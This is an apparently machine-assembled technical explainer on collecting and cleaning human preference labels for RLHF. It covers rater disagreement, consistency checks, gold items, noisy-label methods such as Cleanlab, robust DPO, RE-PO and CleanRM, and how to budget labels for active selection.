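A model can predict the distribution of answers instead of a single winner. In the care home example, a model trained on vote shares predicts 54% for A. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) instead gives one shared network a separate output for each rater, then combines the predicted votes. Across seven tasks, the combined answers were as good as or better than an ordinary model's, and the spread of the predictions better indicated where raters disagreed.

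But a distribution shows how many people disagree without showing who they are. A pool in which everyone is almost indifferent could also produce 54%. The policy still has to give one reply, and under the Bradley-Terry model 54% means that A's reward is 0.16 higher than B's, so the reply Group 2 prefers still has the lower reward, though by a smaller margin.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment. The person running the system must choose whose answers count by deciding how many seats each group gets on a jury. The system then fills the seats with raters drawn at random from those groups, predicts each juror's answer and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median of their averages.

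In the care home example, a jury of twelve with three seats for group 2 gives A an average of 51% support. With a fourth seat for group 2, A's support falls to 47% and B wins. The system can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision, so its users can see how much the decision depends on their choice of jury.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries to judge whether comments were toxic. Their juries gave non-white raters 2.9 times the representation they had in the original data, and 14% of the decisions changed. Whether the new decisions are better depends on whether one accepts the moderators' choice of jurors. A model simulated the jurors, and its predictions differed from their real answers by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on aggregated labels.

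A team can also train a separate reward model for each group and combine the rewards with a rule that protects the worst-off group. The rule scores each response by the lowest reward any group gives it, then picks the response with the highest score. (The name of one such method, MaxMin-RLHF, refers to this rule.) In the care home example, the difference in reward is 0.62 in favour of A for group 1 and 2.20 in favour of B for group 2. Preference pairs reveal only these differences, so the team has to decide where each group's zero lies, and the result depends on that decision:

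| Where each group's zero lies | A's reward: group 1, group 2 | B's reward: group 1, group 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two replies | 0.31, −1.10 | −0.31, 1.10 | B |
| At the reply the group likes less | 0.62, 0 | 0, 2.20 | Tie |

The reward model learns the same difference whether 90% of a group prefer B mildly or strongly, so the larger difference for group 2 doesn't prove that its members care more.

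*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) cites a method by Ramesh and colleagues that gives priority in training to the groups with the largest accumulated penalty, meaning those whose labels the policy fits worst. If the policy predicts the pooled 54% for A, the average penalty per label is 0.67 for group 1 and 0.76 for group 2. Predicting 50% minimizes the larger penalty and gives both groups 0.69. So this version leads the policy to favor neither reply, rather than the one group 2 prefers.

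Rules that protect the worst-off group require the team to decide which groups count. They are also sensitive to noise, because estimates for a small group with few labels are the least certain and may decide the outcome.

### What a label records

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt the assumption, shared by all these methods, that raters have preferences to preserve. They cite a 1964 study of public opinion in which many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They sort labels into four kinds: answers from people who have no view, preferences people make up on the spot from whatever catches their attention, answers to a misread or badly designed question, and genuine preferences. Only the last kind is clearly worth preserving, although a preference made up on the spot may carry some information.

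One person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a dangerous request about a nuclear reactor the maximum harm score in one wording and zero in another. These are extreme examples, and most answers were more consistent. When people rated the harm of two prompts with the same meaning, their scores differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%.

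The researchers also examined 44 cases in which a rating of identical chatbot replies had changed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 of them (57%) as coming from people with no real view. They looked only at these larger changes, so the 57% doesn't show how common such answers are.

Inconsistent raters could still affect the result, because their errors did not cancel out. In the harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is still unknown whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

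A rater can also prefer one response and still find the other acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent, which could be answered with 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia. The study had 20 Malaysian raters and 107 prompts with three responses each, and three raters marked each response as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard a response that most of its raters accepted.

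The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it looks. The raters accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had approved responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses. The study still shows that "Which is better?" and "Is this acceptable?" are different questions. A preference pair records only the answer to the first, and DPO then trains the policy to favour the winner over the other response, even if every rater would have accepted both. A team that wants to keep several good answers can also ask raters whether each response is acceptable on its own.

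Coyne asks why a rater's judgement should count at all, and gives three answers. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public with a right to help decide. The reason determines whom to recruit and how to combine the labels:

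| Role of the raters | Example question | Whom to recruit | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the designers would | Usually one label |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | People with relevant knowledge | Usually one label |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to quote these song lyrics? | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Share of votes |
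| Authority | Should the model take a side in a political controversy? | A random, representative sample | A rule that can be defended as fair |

If the raters in the care home example are extensions of the designers, the designers can overrule all 100 of them. If they are evidence about public opinion, the result is the 54 to 46 split, perhaps with the groups shown separately. If they have authority, majority rule may be fair. One common defence of majority rule is that people who lose on one question can win on others, but that defence fails if group 2 loses every time the groups disagree.

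Coyne argues that many projects give raters incompatible roles, for example by recruiting them to represent the public and then removing those who disagree with the designers. Ouyang and colleagues were more consistent, because they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers and chose raters by agreement with their own labels. Few groups of paid raters would meet Coyne's conditions for authority, which include random or representative selection and designers who agree to be bound by the result.

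### When there is a right answer

Much of the work raters do doesn't require preserving disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that when one response is clearly better and everyone understands the question the same way, disagreement is mostly error and aggregation works. If replies A and B had given different doses of a medicine, one of them wrong, the 46 votes for the wrong dose would not be a viewpoint to preserve. Reliability weights would be the right tool, and a low score for group 2 might show that its members needed better information. Coyne therefore recommends dividing a broad criterion such as helpfulness into parts and collecting labels for each part with a method that suits it. This leaves open how much each part should count.

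A team can find out which kind of disagreement it has by asking the same rater the same question twice, some days apart and mixed in with other cases. The 65% support for A in group 1 could come from 65% of the members always preferring A and the rest always preferring B, in which case everyone would give the same answer both times. Or every member could have a 65% chance of picking A each time, in which case only about 55% of the repeated answers (0.65² + 0.35²) would match. A hundred repeated judgements, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, are enough to distinguish these two extremes.

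Real raters fall in between. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people matched their own earlier choices 68% of the time, as they would if each had a usual answer to every question and gave it 80% of the time. By itself, that much inconsistency would limit agreement to 68% even between two raters with identical tastes. A team can therefore compare how often raters agree with themselves and how often they agree with one another:

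| Same rater, asked twice | Different raters | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Usually agrees | Usually agree | A clear answer, or a bias they share |
| Usually agrees | Often disagree | Different values, different readings of the question, or lasting mistakes |
| Often disagrees | Often disagree | Careless slips, near-ties, or no settled preference |

Repeat questions test whether raters give the same answer twice, so the 18 members of group 2 who prefer B pass if they choose B both times. A score based on agreement with the majority would penalize them. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so removing inconsistent raters is less likely to remove a whole group. But raters also pass if they always click "safe" or are consistently wrong about a fact. Gold items can catch both problems if the correct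 answers don't depend on the rater's values.

When raters are each consistent but disagree with one another, the team still has to find out why. It can reword the question, swap the order of the two responses, or ask a few raters to explain their choices. If "better" meant "more practical" to some raters and "kinder" to others, the remedy is to ask two separate questions. If showing raters a reliable source changes their answers, the disagreement was at least partly about facts. If raters understand the question the same way, accept the same facts, and still choose differently, someone has to decide whose preference the model should follow.

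## Filtering out irrelevant and misleading feedback

Once a team has decided whose preferences the model should follow, it can look for labels that don't express those preferences. Some raters click at random, or paste each case into a chatbot and submit its answer. Others read carefully but reward irrelevant qualities, such as a response's length or confident tone. Some labels are reversed, either because a rater mixed up the buttons or because someone wants the model to promote a product or a political view.

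Checks on raters work best against carelessness, because a careless rater produces many bad labels. Checks on individual labels can find an occasional mistake by a good rater.

### Checking the raters

Teams mix gold items in with ordinary work. When a gold item is a preference pair, the right answer should be clear to anyone who reads both responses. For example, one response might get a famous date wrong or ignore a request for exactly five items. The table shows how often a rater who guesses would pass under three possible rules, and how often a careful rater who gets 95% of gold items right would pass.

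| Rule | Guessing rater passes | Careful rater passes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 right | 17% | 99.9% |
| 9 of 10 right | 1% | 91% |
| 16 of 20 right | 0.6% | 99.7% |

Twenty gold items are enough to distinguish a guessing rater from a careful one almost perfectly. But if one case in ten is a gold item, the guessing rater will also have guessed on about 180 ordinary cases before finishing the twentieth.

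A rater who uses a chatbot will usually pass a check made up of easy items, because chatbots get those right too. Including some items that popular AI models get wrong helps catch these raters.

Gold items can also measure a bias that the whole pool of raters shares. If raters are right on 95% of the gold pairs where the better response is longer, but on only 70% of those where it is shorter, they are rewarding length. Gold pairs with a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one can similarly test whether raters reward a confident tone.

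Response times help identify raters who don't read the responses. At 240 words a minute, reading two 300-word responses takes two and a half minutes, so someone who submits a label after ten seconds can't have read both in full. The minimum time should suit the task, since comparing two short video clips takes only a few seconds. It should also apply to a rater's typical time, not to single labels, because a careful rater may see from the first line that a response is in the wrong language.

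Repeated items are more useful if the two responses swap places the second time, because someone who always clicks the left-hand button will then contradict every earlier choice. On ordinary pairs, real raters may match only about two-thirds of their own choices, so a team needs many repeats to tell them from guessers. Even with 20 repeats, about one guesser in eight would match at least 13 times (65%). Very clear pairs work better, since a rater who is right on 95% of them would give the same answer twice about 90% of the time.

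Strict screening also has a cost, since reliability scores often remove people who merely disagree, as Fleisig and colleagues found.

### Finding suspect labels

Most checks on single labels compare each label with a model's prediction. The model must not have been trained on that label, because a large network can memorise a wrong label and then predict it.

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, is the method behind the open-source library Cleanlab. It has four steps:

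1. Split the data into, say, five parts. Train a model on four of them and predict the labels in the fifth, then repeat until every label has a prediction from a model that never saw it.
2. For each possible label, take the cases that carry it and average the probability that the model gives to it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Suspect a case if the model gives a different label a probability above that label's threshold.
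4. Use the number of suspects to estimate how often raters record one label in place of another, and flag about that many cases.

Suppose raters have marked responses as good or bad, and the model gives those marked good an average probability of 0.80 of being good. This average is the threshold for questioning a "bad" label. A response marked bad is suspect if the model gives it a 0.85 probability of being good, but not if it gives 0.75, although the model rates "good" as more likely than "bad" in both cases. Setting a separate threshold for each label accounts for the model being generally more confident about one label than the other.

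To find possible labeling errors in preference pairs, a team can use the margin between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, as RLTHF does for AI labels. A margin of −2 means the reward model assigned only a 12% probability to the rater's choice. A margin near zero is not a sign of error.

Several reward models can also vote on whether a label is wrong. Suppose five models, each trained on a different sample of labels, estimate the probability that the rater's choice is the better response at 8%, 10%, 12%, 15% and 20%. All five contradict the label, so the rater probably made a mistake. If the estimates are 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%, the models disagree with each other, so they need more labels on such pairs and give little reason to think the rater was wrong. A unanimous vote is weaker evidence of a mistake when all the models started from the same pre-trained network.

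### Why a flag is not proof of an error

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People, through votes on Reddit | 47.8% |

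These figures probably show mostly how hard each dataset's labels are to predict. Treating them as error rates would imply that the raters for HH-RLHF made eleven times as many mistakes as those for HelpSteer, which seems less likely. A model that had learned nothing would contradict about half the labels, and the figure for SHP is close to that.

The study's set-up probably made HH-RLHF look worse than it is. The dataset has about 161,000 training pairs, but the study counted 321,600 samples, so the researchers seem to have judged each response separately. A good response that lost to an even better one is then labelled "rejected". A model that judges that response alone will reasonably contradict the label, even though the rater made no mistake. When Xu and colleagues checked whole pairs from HH-RLHF with a reward model, it contradicted 25% of the labels.

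Published error rates also need careful interpretation. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected rates of 19% to 37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, and 15% to 41% for AI judges on various tasks. These rates count disagreements with a reference, such as an expert's choice, so they include differences of taste.

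A low share of flagged labels does not prove that the labels are right either. If raters always favoured long answers, a model could easily predict their labels, and Cleanlab would flag few of them. Pan and colleagues nonetheless treated HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as trustworthy because Cleanlab had flagged so little in them.

### Dropping, reversing or relabelling

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a filter flags 2,500 labels, of which 1,400 are wrong. If the team drops every flagged label, 7,500 labels remain and 600 of them are wrong. The error rate falls from 20% to 8%, but the team also loses 1,100 correct labels.

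The table compares this with the alternatives. The last column adapts the formula from *COACT* to the case where some labels have half weight. In the original formula, a label with error rate ε is worth (1 − 2ε)² as much as a correct one.

| What the team does with the 2,500 labels | Labels in training | Wrong labels | Error rate | Worth in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 3,600 |
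| Reverses them | 10,000 | 1,700 | 17% | 4,400 |
| Gives them half weight | 10,000 | 2,000 | 15% by weight | 4,700 |
| Drops them | 7,500 | 600 | 8% | 5,300 |
| Has raters who are 80% accurate relabel them | 10,000 | 1,100 | 11% | 6,100 |

Reversing the labels does badly because it makes 1,100 correct labels wrong. It makes sense only for labels that are almost certainly wrong. If 450 of the 500 most suspect labels are wrong, reversing those 500 leaves 50 mistakes among them. Half weight would suit a group of mostly correct labels, but 56% of these are wrong.

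Relabelling gives the best result but requires 2,500 new judgements. The team could instead drop the suspect labels and have the same raters judge 2,500 new cases, and at 80% accuracy the totals would be identical. Suspect cases are probably harder than average, so judging new cases is usually better. Relabelling is worthwhile if experts do it or if new cases are scarce.

In practice, a team has to check its flags to learn how many are right. Experts could judge 100 flagged labels drawn at random. If they find 56 wrong, the true share of wrong labels among those flagged is probably between 46% and 66%, which is too low to justify reversing every flagged label.

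The calculation also treats all good labels as equally useful, but the 1,100 the team loses are the ones the model predicted poorly. Many will come from rare topics or from people with minority tastes, and some may be for cases that the team selected through active learning and paid to have labeled.

### Correcting the training for a known error rate

A team can also keep every label and correct for the average effect of the mistakes. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same known chance ε of being reversed. They replace the DPO penalty with

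[(1 − ε) × L − ε × L′] / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the usual penalty for the recorded label and L′ is the penalty for the opposite one. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, and the policy's implied reward is 1 higher for the better response.

| | Label is right (80%) | Label is wrong (20%) | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.51 |
| Robust DPO | −0.02 | 1.65 | 0.31 |

With perfect labels the penalty would always be 0.31, so on average the correction removes the effect of the errors. But the gap between a right and a wrong label grows from 1 to 1.67, which makes training less stable. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a limit on how far the policy can fall short of the best one. This limit is proportional to 1 / (1 − 2ε) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. Compared with perfect labels, a team needs 2.8 times as many labels for the same guarantee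 if 20% are wrong and 25 times as many if 40% are.

Label smoothing, a simpler alternative, adds ε × L′ where robust DPO subtracts it. This is the same as training on a soft label of 1 − ε for every pair. With ε at 0.2, the loss for each pair is lowest at a reward difference of 1.39. Smoothing prevents extreme confidence but doesn't correct for label errors, so the policy learns a weaker preference than people have. In experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's data with added errors, robust DPO performed better than smoothing or plain DPO.

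The weak point is ε, which the team has to estimate or choose by trying several values. If the true rate is t and the team assumes e, the average penalty for a pair is

[(1 − e − t) × L + (t − e) × L′] / (1 − 2e)

where L now stands for the penalty on the right order and L′ for the penalty on the wrong one. If the true rate is 30% and the team assumes 20%, the wrong order keeps a weight of 0.17. This is like training on labels that are 17% wrong, which is still better than 30%.

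Overestimating the rate is more dangerous. If the true rate is 20% and the team assumes 30%, the wrong order has a weight of −0.25. The policy can then always lower its penalty by widening the reward difference, so it becomes more and more certain. A flexible policy with one label per pair can have this problem even when the assumed rate is correct, because the errors cancel only over many similar labels.

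### Estimating the error rate during training

RE-PO (Cao et al.) weights each label by its estimated chance of being correct and doesn't need a fixed error rate. At the start of training, the policy gives each response about a 50% chance of being preferred, so every label's weight is the assumed reliability of 0.9, and the method amounts to label smoothing. Later, the weights range from near 1 for a label that fits the policy's prediction to 0.08 for a label the policy gives only a 1% chance.

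The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores after training on pairs labelled by reward models, with no errors added. CPO is another method related to DPO.

| Policy and training method | Standard | With label smoothing | With RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-7B, IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B, CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% |
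| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, IPO | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, CPO | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

RE-PO beat standard training in all eight comparisons, but smoothing beat RE-PO in two. Robust DPO scored below plain DPO with both Mistral (28.1%) and Llama (37.3%), possibly because the error rate was badly chosen.

The largest gain, 7.0 points for Mistral with DPO, depended on setting the initial reliability to 0.9. When the researchers started from 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, the score was between 30.9% and 31.4%, less than 3 points above plain DPO. They compared these settings on AlpacaEval 2 itself, so 7.0 points is probably an overestimate.

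The reliability estimates can be accurate. When Cao and colleagues added known amounts of random error to the labels of one or two simulated raters, the estimates closely followed the true values. They also looked at individual labels to which RE-PO gave very low weights, and found cases where the rater had chosen a response that was off-task or didn't fit the prompt.

### Judging a label by its neighbours

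Raters make more mistakes on hard pairs than on easy ones, so a single error rate describes them only crudely. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong on the easy half of the pairs and 35% on the hard half. If robust DPO uses the average error rate of 20% to correct all the labels, the wrong order has an expected weight of 0.25 on the hard pairs and −0.25 on the easy ones, rather than zero.

SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, compares each label with the model's predictions for similar responses. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one arrangement to another at the lowest total cost. Here the method matches recorded labels with the reward model's predictions. Each match costs

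distance between the two responses + penalty for the mismatch between label and prediction

The distance between two responses is small if a frozen language model gives them similar features. Each label marks a single response as good or bad, rather than comparing a pair.

Suppose a rater marked a response as bad, but the model gives it and its neighbours an 80% chance of being good. Matching the label with the model's prediction for the same response has a penalty of 0 for distance plus 1.61 for disagreement. Matching it with a distant response that the model predicts is bad might have a penalty of 3 + 0.22. If the rater had marked the response as good, the penalty would be only 0.22. Ordinary optimal transport matches every label, so the model still learns from the mismatched one. SelectiveRM matches only a share of the labels, such as 80%, and leaves out those with the highest penalties.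 It selects the labels again as the model's predictions change.

The method uses Cleanlab's estimate of the error rate to set the share of labels it keeps. On HH-RLHF, it would therefore ignore about 39% of the labels at each step, whether or not they were wrong.

Pan and colleagues reversed 20% of the training labels in three datasets and tested on unaltered labels. They measured R², the share of the variation in the test labels that the model explains, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. Compared with ordinary training, SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of 15 rival methods reached 0.275, 0.456 and 0.752. Most of the gain came from leaving labels out, since a version that did this without using the distance between responses reached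 0.279 on HelpSteer.

A later method, *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), trains a second network to estimate two error rates for each response: the chance that raters mark it bad if it is good, and the chance that they mark it good if it is bad. Noisy labels alone aren't enough to determine these rates, because a kind of response that raters often mark as bad may really be bad, or it may be good but often mislabeled. CleanRM therefore needs trusted labels for a small part of the data. It adjusts its estimates until the corrected labels match the trusted labels on similar responses, again using optimal transport. It then trains the reward model with the same kind of corrected penalty as robust DPO, but with separate error rates for each response.

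In the main test, 5% of the labels stayed clean. For the rest, the chance that a label was reversed depended on a separate reward model's prediction for each response. The table shows R² on clean labels. TrainRef was the strongest competing method that also used the clean labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
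| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Without correction, the model for HelpSteer did worse than one that always predicts the average. Correcting with a single error rate recovered only part of the loss, which supports using separate rates. The comparison with SelectiveRM is uneven, since SelectiveRM used no clean labels. The study also has no model trained on the clean 5% alone, so it doesn't show how much the other 95% contributed.

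Even a small percentage of clean labels can be a large number. On UltraFeedback, the gains levelled off at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the data. The dataset had about 98,000 labels in the SelectiveRM study, so 3% would be nearly 3,000 expert judgements.

Both papers also trained policies with their reward models and tested those policies on attempts to obtain harmful answers. On HarmBench, one of these tests, a Qwen2.5 policy's share of safe answers rose from 72.7% to 74.5% with SelectiveRM, a difference that could be due to chance. With CleanRM, a Qwen3 policy's share rose from 66.5% to 79.4%.

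### How much harm random errors do

If errors are random, some of them cancel out. When a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the remaining signal is proportional to 1 − 2ε. This leaves 60% of the signal when 20% of the labels are wrong, 20% when 40% are wrong, and none when half are wrong.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels on small policies of 770 million parameters, which they trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts and hold conversations. A larger reward model supplied the labels, to which the researchers added errors, and also judged the trained policy's responses against those of the starting model. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of error lowered the trained policy's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the policy slightly with 45% of labels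 wrong, but made it worse with 50% wrong.

The researchers tested three kinds of error: labels reversed at the same rate everywhere, mistakes concentrated on close pairs, and random mistakes in the scores of single responses. At the same overall rate, all three did similar harm. Filtering out low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of error, but a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't help.

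*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) added errors to human labels from HelpSteer2, which ran from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). It replaced some labels with arbitrary values from this scale in one test, and moved some one step up or down in another. It then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model and tested it on RewardBench.

| Share of labels altered | Score with arbitrary labels | Score with labels moved one step |
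|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

Making half the labels arbitrary leaves only about 21% of all labels pointing the wrong way and turns another 7% into ties, because three of the seven possible values keep the right direction. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, the same change lowered the score only from 0.654 to 0.629. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since the model trained on labels that had all moved one step scored slightly higher than the one trained on unaltered labels.

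The paper calls the one-step moves systematic noise, but each label moved up or down at random, and one step can't reverse a preference. The result shows that the reward model tolerates imprecise ratings, but not what happens when all the raters are biased in the same direction.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out, and a filter trained on the same labels may learn to treat the pattern as correct. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons pair a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one, and raters pick the confident answer 80% of the time. If the filter learns to expect the confident answer, it will flag the 200 correct labels, and dropping them will raise the error rate in this group from 80% to 100%.

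Robust DPO with an assumed error rate of 20% has the same result. It treats the 20% of labels that favour the right answer as the expected mistakes, and trains the policy as if everyone preferred the confident wrong answer. If the same 800 errors had been scattered at random over all 10,000 pairs, most would have been surrounded by correct labels, and either method could have reduced their effect.

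Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail when errors look like a genuine pattern. CleanRM has a better chance of handling such errors because its trusted labels come from outside the noisy data. But 5% of the 1,000 pairs in the example is only 50 labels, and these help only if the experts don't share the bias. CleanRM's experiments did not test a bias towards length or tone.

Another approach is to change the reward model itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds each reward from factors that can't be negative, and training pushes most of them to zero. This is meant to remove incidental cues such as length and phrasing, and the paper reports that its reward model was harder for policies to exploit. But if raters consistently reward length, length predicts their labels well, and a preference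 for fewer factors doesn't specifically target it for removal.

Raters can create such a pattern on purpose. A small group could label ordinary pairs honestly, pass every gold item, and lie only on the 60 pairs about one company's product. Those 60 labels would be 0.6% of 10,000, too few to change the overall error rate much, but they could be all the labels on that product. Limiting how many labels on one topic can come from the same few people makes this harder.

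### Evidence from real errors

In most of these experiments, researchers added errors to labels they had assumed were correct. They therefore knew exactly which labels a method should catch, but the added errors were random, and real errors may not be.

Reversing suspect labels in HH-RLHF, as Xu and colleagues did, and using RE-PO or RGPO on MultiPref have mostly raised the scores that AI judges give to policies trained on real human labels. On MultiPref, RGPO also beat a filter based on the raters' own confidence. Experts didn't rejudge a random sample of the suspect labels in any of the three tests, so the better scores don't show how many of the reversed or down-weighted labels were mistakes and how many were opinions that the model classed as unusual.

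## Using the methods together and testing the result

Choosing cases, adding raters and filtering labels can each improve feedback, but used together they can cancel each other's benefits. A rule that selects uncertain cases picks many near-ties. Raters disagree most on near-ties, and a filter then removes the disputed labels. After paying to find and label these cases, the team trains mostly on easy ones that it could have gotten for less by random sampling.

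### How a filter can discard the selected cases

Suppose a team selects 1,000 preference pairs, has two raters judge each one, and drops every pair on which they disagree. On 700 of the pairs, people in general split 60 to 40, and on the other 300 they split 90 to 10. Two raters agree on 52% of the close pairs and 82% of the clear ones, so the filter drops about 336 close pairs and 54 clear ones. In the close pairs that remain, the raters have picked the more popular response 69% of the time instead of 60%, so the reward model learns a stronger preference than people have.

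In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) found evidence linking a model's uncertainty to raters' disagreement. Five people had labeled each of 3,575 news sentences as factual, opinion or mixed, and three language models gave a probability for each category. When a model labeled a sentence factual or opinion, a lower probability generally meant that fewer of the five people agreed. This did not hold for sentences it labeled mixed. A rule that picks a model's least confident cases will therefore tend to pick those on which people differ. Tests of filters such as SelectiveRM and RE-PO used existing datasets, so they don't show how much a filter removes from actively selected cases.

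When a single label contradicts the model, the rater may have slipped, people may be evenly split, or the model may be wrong. The last possibility is what the team was looking for, and more votes help to identify it. If people are evenly split, two further raters will agree with each other half the time. If 90% of people prefer the same response, they will agree 82% of the time. Four rules follow:

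- Collect extra votes on disputed selected cases before any filter removes them.
- If the further raters back the first one, keep the label, because it probably corrects the model. If they split, train on the share of votes and stop the selection rule from returning to the case.
- Measure raters' reliability on random cases or gold items. Someone who received many selected cases will disagree with colleagues more often.
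- Set the filter's threshold on random cases. If it flags 10% of those and 35% of the selected ones, it is probably reacting to difficulty.

### A budget of 3,000 labels

A team with money for 3,000 labels could start from this plan:

| Purpose | Cases | Votes per case | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random test set | 300 | 3 | 900 |
| Selected training cases | 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 |
| Further votes on disputed training cases | 300 | 2 | 600 |

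The team draws the test set before selecting any training examples, and never trains on it. It then collects the 1,500 training labels in, say, five rounds of 300. If it has no existing reward model, the team has to choose the first round at random. After each round, it compares every new label with the prediction of a reward model trained on the other labels, and sends the 60 examples where the two disagree most to two more raters.

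A test set of 300 cases with three votes each can detect only fairly large differences. If two reward models give different answers on a fifth of the cases, an accuracy gap of less than about 5 percentage points could be due to chance. Spreading the same 900 votes over 900 cases would reduce that to about 3 points, which suits a team that only wants to rank two models. But collecting three votes per case shows how often raters agree, and therefore how accurate any model could be.

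The 600 further votes are the hardest to justify. Suppose half of the 300 disputed labels are wrong, and further raters are right 70% of the time on these hard cases. Taking the majority of three votes on each case then reduces the number of wrong labels from 150 to 90. The formula in *COACT* for the value of noisy labels implies that the disputed labels were worth nothing before the further votes and are equivalent to 48 correct labels after them. If 20% of ordinary labels are wrong, 600 single labels on new cases would be equivalent to 216 correct ones. The further votes are therefore worth collecting only if a correct label on a disputed case improves the model at least 4.5 times as much as one on an ordinary case. That is possible, since the team chose the disputed cases to fill gaps, but the team shouldn't assume it.

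The team can find out cheaply by sending 50 disputed cases to two more raters. If those raters agree with each other only about half the time, most of the cases are near-ties, and the remaining 500 votes should go to new cases. The votes should also go to new cases if the raters nearly always back the first label, because single labels are then good enough. If the raters nearly always back the model, the team can drop the disputed labels without further votes. If they firmly back the first label on some cases and the model on others, it makes sense to pay for votes on the remaining disputed cases, because only more votes can show which cases are which.

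Other results would also change how the money is divided. If the models being compared are only two points apart, the test set needs more cases. If accuracy is still climbing steeply at the end of the fifth round, more of the money should go to training cases.

### Why selected labels misstate quality

The 1,500 training labels look like a free test of the reward model, but they contain too many hard cases. Suppose a team wants to know how often its model picks the wrong response in a pool of 1,000 cases. It has labelled half of the hard cases and an eighth of the easy ones:

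| | Cases | Chance of selection | Labelled | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 200 | 50% | 100 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Easy | 800 | 12.5% | 100 | 5 | 8 | 40 |

The raw error rate is 45 out of 200, or 22.5%. The team corrects it with inverse-probability weighting, which gives each labelled case a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. A hard case then counts as two cases and an easy one as eight, and the estimate becomes 120 errors in 1,000 cases, or 12%.

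The weighted estimate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, roughly what 250 random labels would give, so selection saved only about 50 labels. The large weight on easy cases limits the gain. Three more errors among them would have raised the estimate to 14.4%.

Weighting works only if every case had a known chance of selection above zero. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring cases gives the others no chance, and no later calculation can correct for their absence. The team should instead draw cases at random, giving higher-scoring cases a higher chance, and record each case's chance at the time of the draw. For each case, it must also test a prediction that the model made before training on that case's label.

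### Active statistical inference

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combined these weights with a model's predictions for all the cases, including the unlabelled ones:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ [f + (L/π) × (y − f)]

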